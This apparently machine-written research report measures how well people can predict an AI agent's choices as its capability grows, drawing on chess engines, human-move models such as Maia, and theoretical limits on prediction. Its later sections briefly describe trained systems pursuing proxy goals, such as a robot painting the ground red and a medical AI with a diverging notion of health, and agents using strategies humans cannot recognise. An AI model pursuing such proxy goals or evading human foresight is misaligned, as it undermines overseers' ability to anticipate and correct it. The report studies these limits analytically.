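# Measuring how predictable an AI agent's choices remain to people as its capability grows

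## What does it mean for an AI's choices to be predictable to people?

The human predictability of an AI agent is how well a person, or a model standing in for a person, can say in advance which action the agent will choose. It matters to anyone who supervises, works beside or writes rules for an agent. Many people expect it to fall as agents become more capable. Chess is the best place to start measuring whether it does, how fast, and in which situations, because it has engines (programs that play a board game) at every strength from novice to far beyond the world champion, and a common numerical scale for that strength. It also has human models, which estimate how likely a human player of a given strength is to make each move.

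In ordinary speech, though, "predictable" covers several different things, and a single chess position is enough to pull them apart.

### Three questions about one position

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses a chess position as an example of a choice that goes against human instinct. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, is playing White and about to make its 37th move. Its queen and rooks are ready to attack on the kingside, the right half of the board from White's side, where Black's king has lost some of its protection.

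Most players would press on in this position by capturing on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1, on White's first row. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint of the same study, adds that one of the world's best grandmasters also chose the rook capture and thought it was the only way for White to equalise. Human predictability is poor here even when the forecaster is an expert.

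AlphaZero's moves are hard to predict partly because of how it chooses them. A neural network first produces a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action. The most probable moves serve as candidates, much like the handful a human player would consider. The program then searches through possible continuations before it chooses. A forecaster who favors the move the network rates most probable can still be wrong, because the search may lead the program to choose a different one.

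Legibility is how easily an observer can work out an agent's goal or reasoning from what it does or writes. AlphaZero's queen retreat is part of a plan to move White's pieces to the queenside, with the queen going from c1 to c4. Someone who saw only the retreat would struggle to guess the plan, because it is slow and the move takes pressure off Black's king. The line of calculation that the researchers extracted from AlphaZero's search is more legible than the move alone. In another of their positions, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, while AlphaZero put it on g5. After reading AlphaZero's continuation, the grandmaster could explain that the bishop provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's position, and only then goes back to e3. So people can understand a choice afterwards even when they failed to foresee it.

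Outcome predictability is how well one can foresee the result an agent will bring about, whatever actions it takes to get there. For example, AlphaZero's calculation ends with White better, but a spectator can predict who will win without following any of it, by looking up how strong the players are.

A spectator can predict a game from the players' ratings, which are numbers for playing strength computed from wins and losses. In the table that FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses for its Elo ratings, a 200-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 76 percent. This score counts a draw as half a point, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. If no games are drawn, the favourite wins 76 in 100. If 48 are drawn, 52 wins and no losses give the same score. The chance of an outright win is therefore between 52 and 76 percent, depending on how often the players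 draw.

Real favourites do a little worse than that. In *The Elo rating system*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2011) compared the table with 1.54 million rated games and found that players with a 240-point advantage scored about 76 percent, not the 80 percent listed in the table. His correction shrinks every rating gap by a sixth, which gives a 200-point favourite an expected score of about 72 percent. Even so, somebody who could not suggest a single sensible move can use two ratings and the table to forecast the result fairly well.

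Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* starts from this oddity. A weak player trying to guess Garry Kasparov's next move can only look for the best move, and would make exactly the same guess for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. The belief that Kasparov is the stronger of the two has to show itself somewhere else, namely in the expected result. (Doubt about an agent's actions combined with confidence in its success goes by the name of Vingean uncertainty.)

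*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "validity indicators", such as performance and safety. The paper argues that for generative models, whose outputs are supposed to be new, forecasting these indicators makes more sense than forecasting behaviour in full. That seems right when the indicator captures everything the forecaster cares about, as in chess, where only the result matters. But a supervisor who knows that a software agent will finish its task may still want to know which files it will delete along the way.

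### The robot's reach

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable robot motion from legible robot motion. A motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

Their standard example is a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand side by side. An observer who knows which object is the target expects an efficient motion, more or less a straight line. But a straight line tells little to an observer who doesn't know the target, because for much of its length it could lead to either object. A hand that swings wide, away from the other object, reveals its target early.

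An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of the swing. The robot's hand starts at the origin, with two cups ten units ahead, one two units to the left and the other two units to the right. The robot wants the left cup. The observer initially thinks both cups equally likely, expects short paths, and treats a path as about 2.7 times less likely (a factor of *e*) for each extra unit of length. Halfway along the straight line, the hand is at (−1, 5), which is 5.10 units from the left cup and 5.83 from the right. The difference of 0.73 gives odds of about 2 to 1, so the observer is 68 percent sure of the left cup. If the hand instead goes through (−4, 5), the distances from there are 5.39 and 7.81, the odds are about 11 to 1, and the observer is 92 percent sure. This makes the motion more legible, but it also makes it less predictable, because the whole path grows from 10.2 units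 to 11.8 and an observer who knew the goal from the start would think it only a fifth as likely as the straight line.

Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its intent clearer only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) presents an algorithm that deliberately departs from the motion people expect, within a set bound. In tests with novices, legibility rose inside the bound, but outside it the motion became confusing and people were less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

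The robotics definitions apply only partly to chess. They assume that an observer who knows the goal can work out the sensible way to reach it, which is reasonable for a robot arm reaching for a cup. In the chess position, everybody knows that White wants to win, but the grandmaster still expected the wrong move because they could not see which move served that goal. Observers miss intermediate aims, such as bringing the queen round to c4, for the same reason. A strong engine can therefore be unpredictable without hiding anything or behaving erratically, and telling people its final goal more clearly would not help them much.

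### Feeling able to predict

People also have an opinion about how well they can predict a system, which needs its own measure. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) built a questionnaire for this in *Perceived System Predictability*. They asked 20 crowdworkers what it means to understand an AI system, and another 20 what it means to feel able to predict one. They then wrote 60 candidate statements based on the answers and the theory of uncertainty. Six experts rated the statements for relevance and clarity. Another 25 crowdworkers put the remaining statements into their own words and explained their ratings, which helped the researchers find ambiguous statements and, after merging some, narrow the list to twelve. The researchers kept six of these after 200 people rated them, having watched a fictional program sort coloured shapes into two classes. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement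 from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

The six statements cover three aspects of predictability, with two statements for each. The epistemic aspect concerns whether the person has seen enough of the system's behaviour to predict it. The aleatory aspect concerns whether the behaviour follows a consistent pattern or involves chance, like a die roll, in which case watching it for longer won't make it easier to predict. Effective predictability is the person's overall sense that they can tell what the system will do, and the researchers hold that it includes more than the other two combined. The three aspects were barely distinguishable in the data. Their scores correlated at between 0.88 and 0.90, and a single overall score described the answers about as well as three separate scores.

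The distinction is still useful for measured predictability because it suggests two reasons a forecaster may fail. The program may pick its moves at random from its policy, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be, or it may only be unfamiliar, in which case it becomes easier to forecast with exposure. The grandmasters' trouble with AlphaZero seems closer to the second case, though they lacked skill as much as examples. In the first round of the study, the four grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying its calculations for those puzzles, they found it in 24 of 51 new ones. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since four people is a small sample and the exercise may have prompted them to look for strange moves.

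Schuff and colleagues tested whether people who find a program more predictable are also better at predicting it. They used a second group of 200 people and a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for the words. Participants saw 20 labelled examples, predicted the labels for new sentences and then filled in the questionnaire. The correlation between how predictable the program felt and how often people predicted it correctly was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a statistical model that adjusted for trust and other factors, however, people who felt the program was more predictable did predict it somewhat better. People who trusted the program more predicted worse.

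The two measures also responded to different changes. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people's predictions got worse, but their sense of predictability did not drop. When the researchers showed the importance of each word as a heatmap instead of a bar chart, people's sense of predictability rose, but their accuracy did not change. The noisy versions had only 25 participants each, so the study could have missed a small drop in the sense of predictability. The program was also far simpler than a language model, and participants could judge for themselves whether a review was positive, which may have given them a false sense of knowing what the program would do. Still, the result is enough reason not to accept "users find it predictable" as evidence that they can predict it. Expectations about capability may also affect people's answers, since some of the crowdworkers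 in the early interviews associated a little unpredictability with a more powerful system.

### What a measurement has to fix

The rest of this report focuses on measured human predictability, and in particular the predictability curve, which plots it against the agent's capability. Drawing that curve requires choosing who makes the predictions, which of the agent's decisions to sample, and what counts as more capable.

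Predictability depends on both the agent and the person predicting it. A beginner and a grandmaster will predict the same chess engine with different accuracy, and so will two grandmasters if only one has studied its games. The wording of the question also matters. Schut and colleagues asked their grandmasters to solve puzzles, so the 13 hits in 52 measure how often they agreed with AlphaZero, not how well they could predict it. In the last round, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. They might have scored higher if they had been asked to guess what the engine would do.

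The choice of which decisions to test can change the result just as much. Anyone can predict that an engine will retake a queen. The puzzles in the grandmaster study are near the opposite extreme of difficulty. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, then kept those that seemed absent from human games. A hit rate of one in four on these puzzles is therefore weak evidence of how well people would predict moves in an ordinary game. People also mispredict some moves for reasons unrelated to depth. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero pushed a pawn in a way that made the draw certain. A grandmaster objected that no human would do this, since other moves also held the draw and gave the opponent chances to go wrong. To AlphaZero, all the drawing moves were equally good, because it was trained on the assumption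 that its opponent was as strong as itself.

Chess ratings measure an engine's capability, but an engine can gain rating points through longer training, which changes its policy, or through more search on top of the same policy, and the two may not affect a human forecaster's accuracy equally. Engines with the same rating can also differ in style, since one may play like a very good human and another like AlphaZero. A curve drawn from one family of engines therefore describes only that family until someone repeats the study with another. Outside games, there is usually no shared pool of opponents to compute a rating from, so a study has to pick a substitute, such as a score on a set of tasks.

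## Why might a more capable agent be harder to predict?

The usual argument that the predictability curve will fall began with a problem in writing fiction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that nobody could write it. An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others applied the same argument to machines on Arbital, an online reference site about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

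### Copying the stronger player

According to *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. If a weaker chess player could predict the move Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would make in every position, they could make the same moves and play at least as well as Deep Blue. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all of its moves. Deep Blue's programmers had to give up foreseeing its every move to build a program that played better than they did.

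The claim applies only to complicated domains. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives tic-tac-toe as an exception. A perfect program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because that person can play perfectly too.

The principle also assumes that the forecaster has no machine to help. A commenter on the Arbital page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true, but it would take impossibly long. The principle is about forecasters with limited time and computing power, so a study of predictability has to state those limits, including whether the forecaster can run a copy of the engine.

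A person can also foresee a move but be unwilling to play it. A commenter on *more on predicting agents*, a forum post about prediction as a measure of intelligence, imagined Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can perfectly predict what the other will do but thinks their own approach is better, so one of them may still be weaker. A perfect forecaster of Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue, but only by trusting the forecasts over their own judgement. The grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another followed their own judgement instead.

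### Confidence in the result

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from ordinary ignorance. Before each of Deep Blue's chess moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5 percent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast is the same for both programs, so you should expect them to surprise you equally often. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

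Surprising moves also mean different things in the two games. Deep Blue plays whatever its calculations rate highest, so if it makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than the best move you could see, and you can expect the rest of the game to go worse for you. When RandomBlue makes an unlikely move, it has probably drawn a bad one, and your prospects improve. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out from the move probabilities alone how each game was likely to end. People can't, so they hold beliefs about the result that their move forecasts do not contain. A score for move forecasts therefore cannot, on its own, distinguish a superhuman agent from an erratic one.

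Confidence in the result depends on knowing what the agent wants. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives a passenger to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict the turns but is sure of arriving, because they know where the friend means to go and trust the friend's driving. If the passenger were wrong about the destination, a better driver would be more likely to take them somewhere other than the airport.

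Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. This depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board, but the novice still knows it won't knock the board over. An agent can also be uncontainable without being superior, if it searches a part of the space of strategies that people handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be read this way, so a surprise is weak evidence that the agent is smarter than the person it surprised.

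### How often must prediction fail?

The copying argument implies that a weaker player can't predict every move a stronger one makes, but not how often the weaker player will be wrong. Predicting 39 of an engine's 40 moves is consistent with Vinge's principle, because the one missed may be the move that wins the game. The principle also doesn't imply that the share of moves predicted correctly must fall each time the engine improves.

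Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, suggests as a simple rule that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent, but offers no measurements to support it. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives a reason why predictability might decline gradually. To predict an agent's behaviour, a forecaster has to capture the agent's model of its environment, and more intelligent agents have better models, so the forecaster has more to capture with each improvement. But a forecaster of actions only needs to get the action right, and a crude model of the environment often leads to the same action as a detailed one.

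The forum post models an agent that acts according to a polynomial of degree *k* and a forecaster who can represent only polynomials up to degree *j*. If *j* is smaller than *k*, the forecaster will be wrong in some cases, but the size of the errors depends on which inputs the forecaster checks. For example, if the agent squares its input and the forecaster can use only straight lines, the line *x* − 1/8 is never off by more than 1/8 for inputs between 0 and 1. At an input of 3, the line gives 2.875, while the agent's answer is 9. A forecaster who sampled only inputs between 0 and 1 would think the agent highly predictable.

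### Good agents make the same good choices

There is also an older argument that capable agents should be easier to predict. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considered how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. The best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to follow the program step by step, and tracing the electricity through the circuits was hopeless in practice. The best remaining method was to assume that the computer would make the most rational move and work out what that move was. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

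An agent's mistakes make it harder to predict with this method, because there are many ways to blunder and often only one good move. Another commenter on the forum post made the same point about arithmetic, noting that a child who is asked for 2 + 2 may answer "green", whereas an adult will say 4. Dennett acknowledged that the method fails if the position has no single best move, or if the forecaster is worse than the computer at finding it. Vinge's principle concerns the second condition.

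An invented example shows how the two effects combine. An agent faces 100 decisions, of which 60 are easy, 25 are moderate and 15 are deep, meaning that finding the best action requires looking further ahead than the forecaster can. The forecaster always predicts the action that seems natural to a competent person. A novice takes that action in 50 percent of the easy decisions and 30 percent of the others. A peer of the forecaster takes it in 95 percent of the easy decisions and 80 percent of the others. A superhuman agent always takes it in the easy and moderate decisions, where it is the best action, and never in the deep ones, where it is not.

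| Decisions | Number | Expected matches: novice | Peer | Superhuman agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 30 | 57 | 60 |
| Moderate | 25 | 7.5 | 20 | 25 |
| Deep | 15 | 4.5 | 12 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 42 | 89 | 85 |

Predictability more than doubles from the novice to the peer, then falls by only four points for the superhuman agent. The superhuman agent may still be harder to supervise than the peer because of where its misses occur. Eight of the peer's 11 misses come in easy and moderate decisions, where the forecaster's suggestion was at least as good as the peer's choice, while all 15 of the superhuman agent's misses come in decisions where it foresees more than the forecaster does.

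Whether a more capable agent is harder to predict depends on how many decisions are deep. If the number of moderate decisions stays at 25 in 100 and deep ones replace easy ones, the superhuman agent is harder to predict than the peer only when more than about 10 decisions in 100 are deep. With 5 deep decisions, the forecaster matches the superhuman agent 95 times and the peer about 90 times, so the superhuman agent is more predictable. With 30, the forecaster matches the superhuman agent 70 times and the peer 87 times. The real proportions can't be derived from theory, which is why the measured agreement between engines and human models in chess matters.

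### Two agents with the same record

A forecaster can also fail regardless of skill. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much an observer with complete data on an agent's past behaviour could infer about its choices in a new environment.

Bellot and colleagues describe both the world and the agent with structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from other variables and from unobserved background factors. Anyone who knows the rules can work out what would happen if somebody intervened to set one of the variables. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it had such a model and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under it. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision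 in the environment where people observed it. The observer also knows those probabilities, but not the rules in the agent's model.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. Two of the types have one level of blood pressure and three have another. At the first level, treatment A works for one type and B works for both, so the patients A helps at that level are 20 percent of all patients, and those B helps are 40 percent. The hospital wants to use the AI on patients who also take a second drug, which puts everybody at the first level, where nobody has ever observed the other three types.

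Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the original data equally well. In the first, B would work for 80 percent of the patients on the second drug and A for 20 percent, so the AI would choose B. In the second, B would work for 40 percent and A for 80 percent, so it would choose A. An observer could watch the AI in the original environment forever without learning which model describes it.

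The data still narrow the range of possible differences between the treatments. Without any data, B could be anywhere from 100 percentage points behind A to 100 points ahead. With the data, B is at worst 40 points behind, if it works for none of the three unseen types and A works for all of them, and at best 80 points ahead. Since either treatment could still be better, the observer can't rule out either one.

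An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be suboptimal under every model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one. With only two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. With ten possible actions they differ a lot, because a supervisor might rule out the three dangerous ones without knowing which of the other seven the agent will choose.

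For an outcome that is either good or bad, and with no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision *d\** in favour of decision *d* exactly when

P_d(good, z) > P_d\*(good, z) + 1 − P_d\*(z).

Here *z* is the state that the intervention imposes, and each probability refers to the original environment under the decision in the subscript. The left side assumes the worst case for *d*, that it fails for everyone the observer has not seen in state *z*. The right side assumes the best case for *d\**, that it works for all of them. In the medical example, B doesn't meet the condition, because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. Suppose instead that 90 percent of the original patients had been at the first level, and that patients who were at that level and for whom B worked made up 70 percent of the population, compared with 30 percent for A (again, invented numbers). Then 0.7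 exceeds 0.3 + 0.1, and the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A. The agent is just as capable as before, but its choice is easier to predict because the new situation is closer to the old one.

Observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the bounds disappear, and no amount of past behaviour rules anything out.

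The observer can predict the agent's choices only by assuming grounding and good decision-making, so capability itself is not what makes an agent hard to predict. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the medical AI's probabilities to be slightly wrong, the worst case for B went from 40 points behind to 55, and the worst case for A went from 80 behind to 88. An agent that notices only large differences in utility is also harder to predict, because the observer needs a bigger gap before ruling out any choice. Capable agents may still be harder to predict in practice if people use them in more unfamiliar situations.

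### Is prediction impossible in principle?

Yampolskiy presents a proof that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. This is the same as the copying argument, and it also leaves room for partial prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently".

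A different argument uses the halting problem. No program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) imagined an AI that runs an arbitrary program and starts harming people if the program halts. A checker that could always tell whether an AI was safe would then solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are also pessimistic about prediction, point out that this argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, no general method can decide whether a program will behave like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators because they only need to understand the particular program they are building.

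Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their own argument on self-prediction. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If there were a fairly simple procedure for predicting whether a system's behaviour would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. They conclude that no such procedure can exist. This claim is more ambitious than Vinge's principle, because it applies to outcomes as well as to individual actions. But the argument only rules out predicting with certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high probability, for example when they know that they won't have ice cream for dinner, an example the paper itself gives. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that their argument doesn't cover probabilistic forecasts, though they doubt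 that anyone can yet produce such forecasts with provable error margins for highly intelligent systems.

For many purposes, it is enough to know the limits on what an agent will do. Bellot and colleagues note that if the observer can rule out every unsafe decision, weak predictability amounts to a safety guarantee, even when the agent's actual choice remains unknown. Yampolskiy also collects several examples of what might stay predictable. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics exclude some futures, however intelligent the agents in them are. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some physical processes can be predicted at a coarser level even though there is no shortcut for predicting them in detail.

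However, a bound is only as reliable as the forecaster's knowledge of the domain. Yudkowsky describes an agent as strongly uncontainable if it can use facts people don't know to form strategies they wouldn't recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could understand running river water over its surfaces, but wouldn't see from a sketch that an air conditioner would work. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that where such strategies exist, people may be unable to set a low ceiling on what the agent can achieve. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because the rules are fixed and public, but it could arise for an agent that works with software, markets or people.

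Bounds on outcomes also require some knowledge of the goal, which is harder to learn for a trained system than for a chess player. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Once it is outside and has access to red paint, it covers the ground in red, because it had learned to prefer red ground. Bellot and colleagues quantify a similar problem. If their medical AI pursues its own notion of health, and this agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90 percent of the cases that the measure counts as healthy, the guaranteed limit on how far B could fall behind rises from 40 to 64 points, and the limit for A rises from 80 to 82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, both limits rise to 100, and the observer can learn nothing from the AI's past behaviour about which treatment it will choose.

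## How do chess models predict what a human of a given rating will play?

To measure how often an agent departs from the move that seems natural to people, researchers first have to identify that move. Neural networks trained on records of human games can now predict it for players of almost any rating. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) presented the first of these models, Maia, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, and later work has largely kept their procedure.

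### Nine networks for nine ratings

The data came from Lichess, a free website where people had played more than a billion games by 2020. Lichess publishes the games with every move and both players' ratings, which it computes with Glicko-2, a system derived from Elo. The average rating was 1525, and one player in ten was rated above 2000.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted the games into nine bins, each 100 rating points wide, from the 1100s to the 1900s. They kept only games between players in the same bin and set aside 10,000 games from each bin as a test set. They left out the fastest games, in which each player has a minute or less. They also dropped the first ten plies of every game (five moves by each player), because people often play openings from memory. Finally, they dropped any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock, because hurried players may move almost at random. Each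 test set contained about 500,000 positions after these exclusions.

Maia has the same type of network as AlphaZero but learns from human games instead of games against itself. For each position in these games, it gives every move a probability, and training raises the probability of the move the human made, even if it was a blunder. Each of the nine networks learned from 12 million games in a single rating bin. In the test, a network's prediction is the legal move with the highest probability, and its score is the share of positions in which the human played that move. This score is top-1 agreement, which chess researchers call move-matching accuracy.

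Maia also receives the previous 12 plies (six moves by each player), which raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. How a position arose hardly ever changes which move is best, but it often helps predict a person's next move, because people follow plans and their earlier moves reveal their weaknesses.

When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search ten continuations before choosing a move, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 points, and searching more continuations made no further difference. This is probably because search steers a program away from moves that fail a few turns later, and players rated between 1100 and 1900 often make such moves. Without search, Maia picks the move that looks most natural at first sight, which is a better guess at what these players will do.

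The published peak accuracies range from 50.8 percent, for the network trained on players rated in the 1100s, to 52.9 percent, for the one trained on players in the 1900s. Ordinary engines did worse at every rating from 1100 to 1900, even when weakened to a human level. Each network was most accurate for players near the rating it was trained on, and less accurate for stronger and weaker players. The 1900 network, for example, predicted only 46 percent of the moves of players in the 1100s. Some decline is unavoidable, because players of different strengths choose different moves in the same position and each network predicts only one.

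Each network's accuracy usually peaked on players one rating bin above those it was trained on. A hypothetical example suggests why. Suppose 40 percent of 1500-rated players find the good move in a position, and the rest split equally among three mistakes. A network trained on these players will predict the good move, since no single mistake is as common. If 45 percent of 1600-rated players find that move, the network will be more accurate on them than on the players it learned from. In other positions, most 1500-rated players make the same tempting capture, so the network predicts it, but stronger players avoid it. These positions lower the network's accuracy more as the tested players get stronger, and eventually its overall accuracy starts to fall.

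The nine networks still made many of the same predictions. The ones trained at 1100 and 1900 predicted the same move in 65 percent of positions, so a forecaster with only a rough idea of a player's rating doesn't lose much accuracy.

### One model for every rating

Separate networks for each rating level can make predictions that don't fit how players improve. One may predict that 1300-rated players find a good move, the next that 1400-rated players miss it, and a third that 1500-rated players find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input.

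Maia-2 first converts the board into a stack of 8-by-8 grids, each of which responds to a pattern the network has learned. An attention layer then combines the grids, setting how much weight each one receives. Each rating band has its own list of learned numbers, and the weights depend partly on the lists for the two players. This method, which Tang and colleagues call skill-aware attention, means that a pattern strong players notice and weak ones overlook can count for more when the rating is higher.

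Maia-2 learned from 169 million games and correctly predicted an average of 53.25 percent of human moves across three groups of players, compared with 51.39 percent for the best of the original Maia networks. When trained only on the original networks' data, it reached 52.74 percent, so most of the gain came from the design. Its predictions also changed more sensibly with rating, as the probability it gave the correct move rose steadily from the lowest rating to the highest in 27 percent of positions, up from 1 percent with the original networks. Changing the player's rating altered up to 22 percent of the predicted moves, while changing the opponent's rating altered at most 6 percent.

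Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie to predict the next move in a game from the moves before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. They started from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. Every game begins with a marker for each player's rating. Each marker is a blend of two learned markers, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000, so a 1750-rated player gets equal parts of both. Nearby ratings therefore have nearly the same marker, and the model can learn about one rating from games played at ratings close to it.

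Allie also predicts how long a human would think about a move and who will win. One version uses these predictions to search, exploring more continuations in positions where it expects people to take longer. Search raised its overall accuracy at predicting moves only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, with a visible benefit for players rated 2300 and above. This differs from the result for Maia, whose test players were all rated below 2300. The two studies used different networks and search settings, so player strength may not explain the difference, but it would make sense for search to help predict players who search well themselves.

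*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the current model in the Maia series. Maia-3 treats the 64 squares of the board as separate inputs and uses attention weights to set how much information each square receives from the others. An added term adjusts these weights according to the position and the way pieces move, so a rook's square can be linked strongly to the squares a rook's move away, even at the far end of the board. The model takes the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. It was trained on blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that weak, average and strong players count equally.

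Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had collected from blitz games played in 2022, again excluding openings and moves made in the last 30 seconds.

| Model | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
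| GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Original Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million in total | 51.6% |

Six years of work have raised the score by 5.5 percentage points. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same set of positions. Maia-2 scores 52.0 percent here and 53.25 percent in its own paper because the positions differ.

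A rating can also be given in words. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) attached a language model to a strong chess network without changing the network's weights. A written prompt describing the players' ratings or the opening then changes the probability of each move. UniMaia predicted 55.5 percent of moves on the same blitz benchmark, while Allie predicted 56.4 percent when Siu and Istead ran it. UniMaia was trained on about 67 million positions, compared with 9 billion for Maia-2.

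None of the models in the table uses the time left on the clock as an input. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, added the clocks and the players' recent pace to Maia-3's design. They trained two versions the same way, except that one had the clock input left blank. Including the clock raised accuracy by 0.73 points overall and by 2.45 points when players had less than 5 percent of their starting time left. When time was that short, people blundered in 11.6 percent of positions. Moves sampled from the predictions of the version with the clock were blunders 11.4 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for the version without it. A forecaster who ignores the clock therefore underestimates how often people blunder when they are short of time.

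A larger version of Dziwniel and Lu's model beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points on games from May 2026. Their test included very fast games and moves made in time trouble, both of which Maia-3's training data excluded, so the lead is weaker evidence that the larger model is better at predicting moves when players have enough time.

### Engine evidence and the strongest players

Models that predict human moves have the most trouble with elite players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tries to improve the predictions with help from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. It uses a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 to pick the 16 moves a human is most likely to play. Stockfish scores each of these moves, and a small network then adjusts the move's probability based on Maia-3's estimate, Stockfish's score, the gap between that score and the best one, and the move's rank. The adjustments are all zero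 before training, so Matilda starts out identical to Maia-3 and every improvement comes from what Carlson added.

Suppose Maia-3 gives 50 percent to a natural capture and 20 percent to a quiet defensive move, but Stockfish's analysis shows that the capture loses a piece. Matilda can learn that a 3000-rated player will probably see this, and can shift probability from the capture to the defensive move.

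Carlson measured the improvement mainly in log loss, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the moves people actually play. The table excludes accounts that Lichess had marked as engines or cheats. The last column is for a version that also has a learned profile of each player's style. Adding the profile changes the log loss by about 1 percent or less in most bands.

| Player's Lichess rating | Reduction in log loss | Moves predicted by Maia-3 | Moves predicted by Matilda with player profiles |
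|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| 2600–2700 | 0.6% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| 2700–2800 | 0.6% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 12.0% | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| 3000 and above | 21.9% | 61.1% | 68.4% |

The top band covers only 105 players, but 91 percent of them became easier to predict. The gain in that band was 18.5 percent when Carlson counted only blitz games, the kind Maia-3 was trained on.

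The sudden jump at 2800 comes partly from how Carlson prepared the data. Stockfish analysed blitz positions only for players rated 2800 or higher, so Matilda usually had no engine evidence for the lower bands. In the slower rapid games, Stockfish also analysed the moves of players in the 2700s, and the gain for that band was 6.8 percent. Some of this gain may be because Matilda was trained on rapid games and Maia-3 was not.

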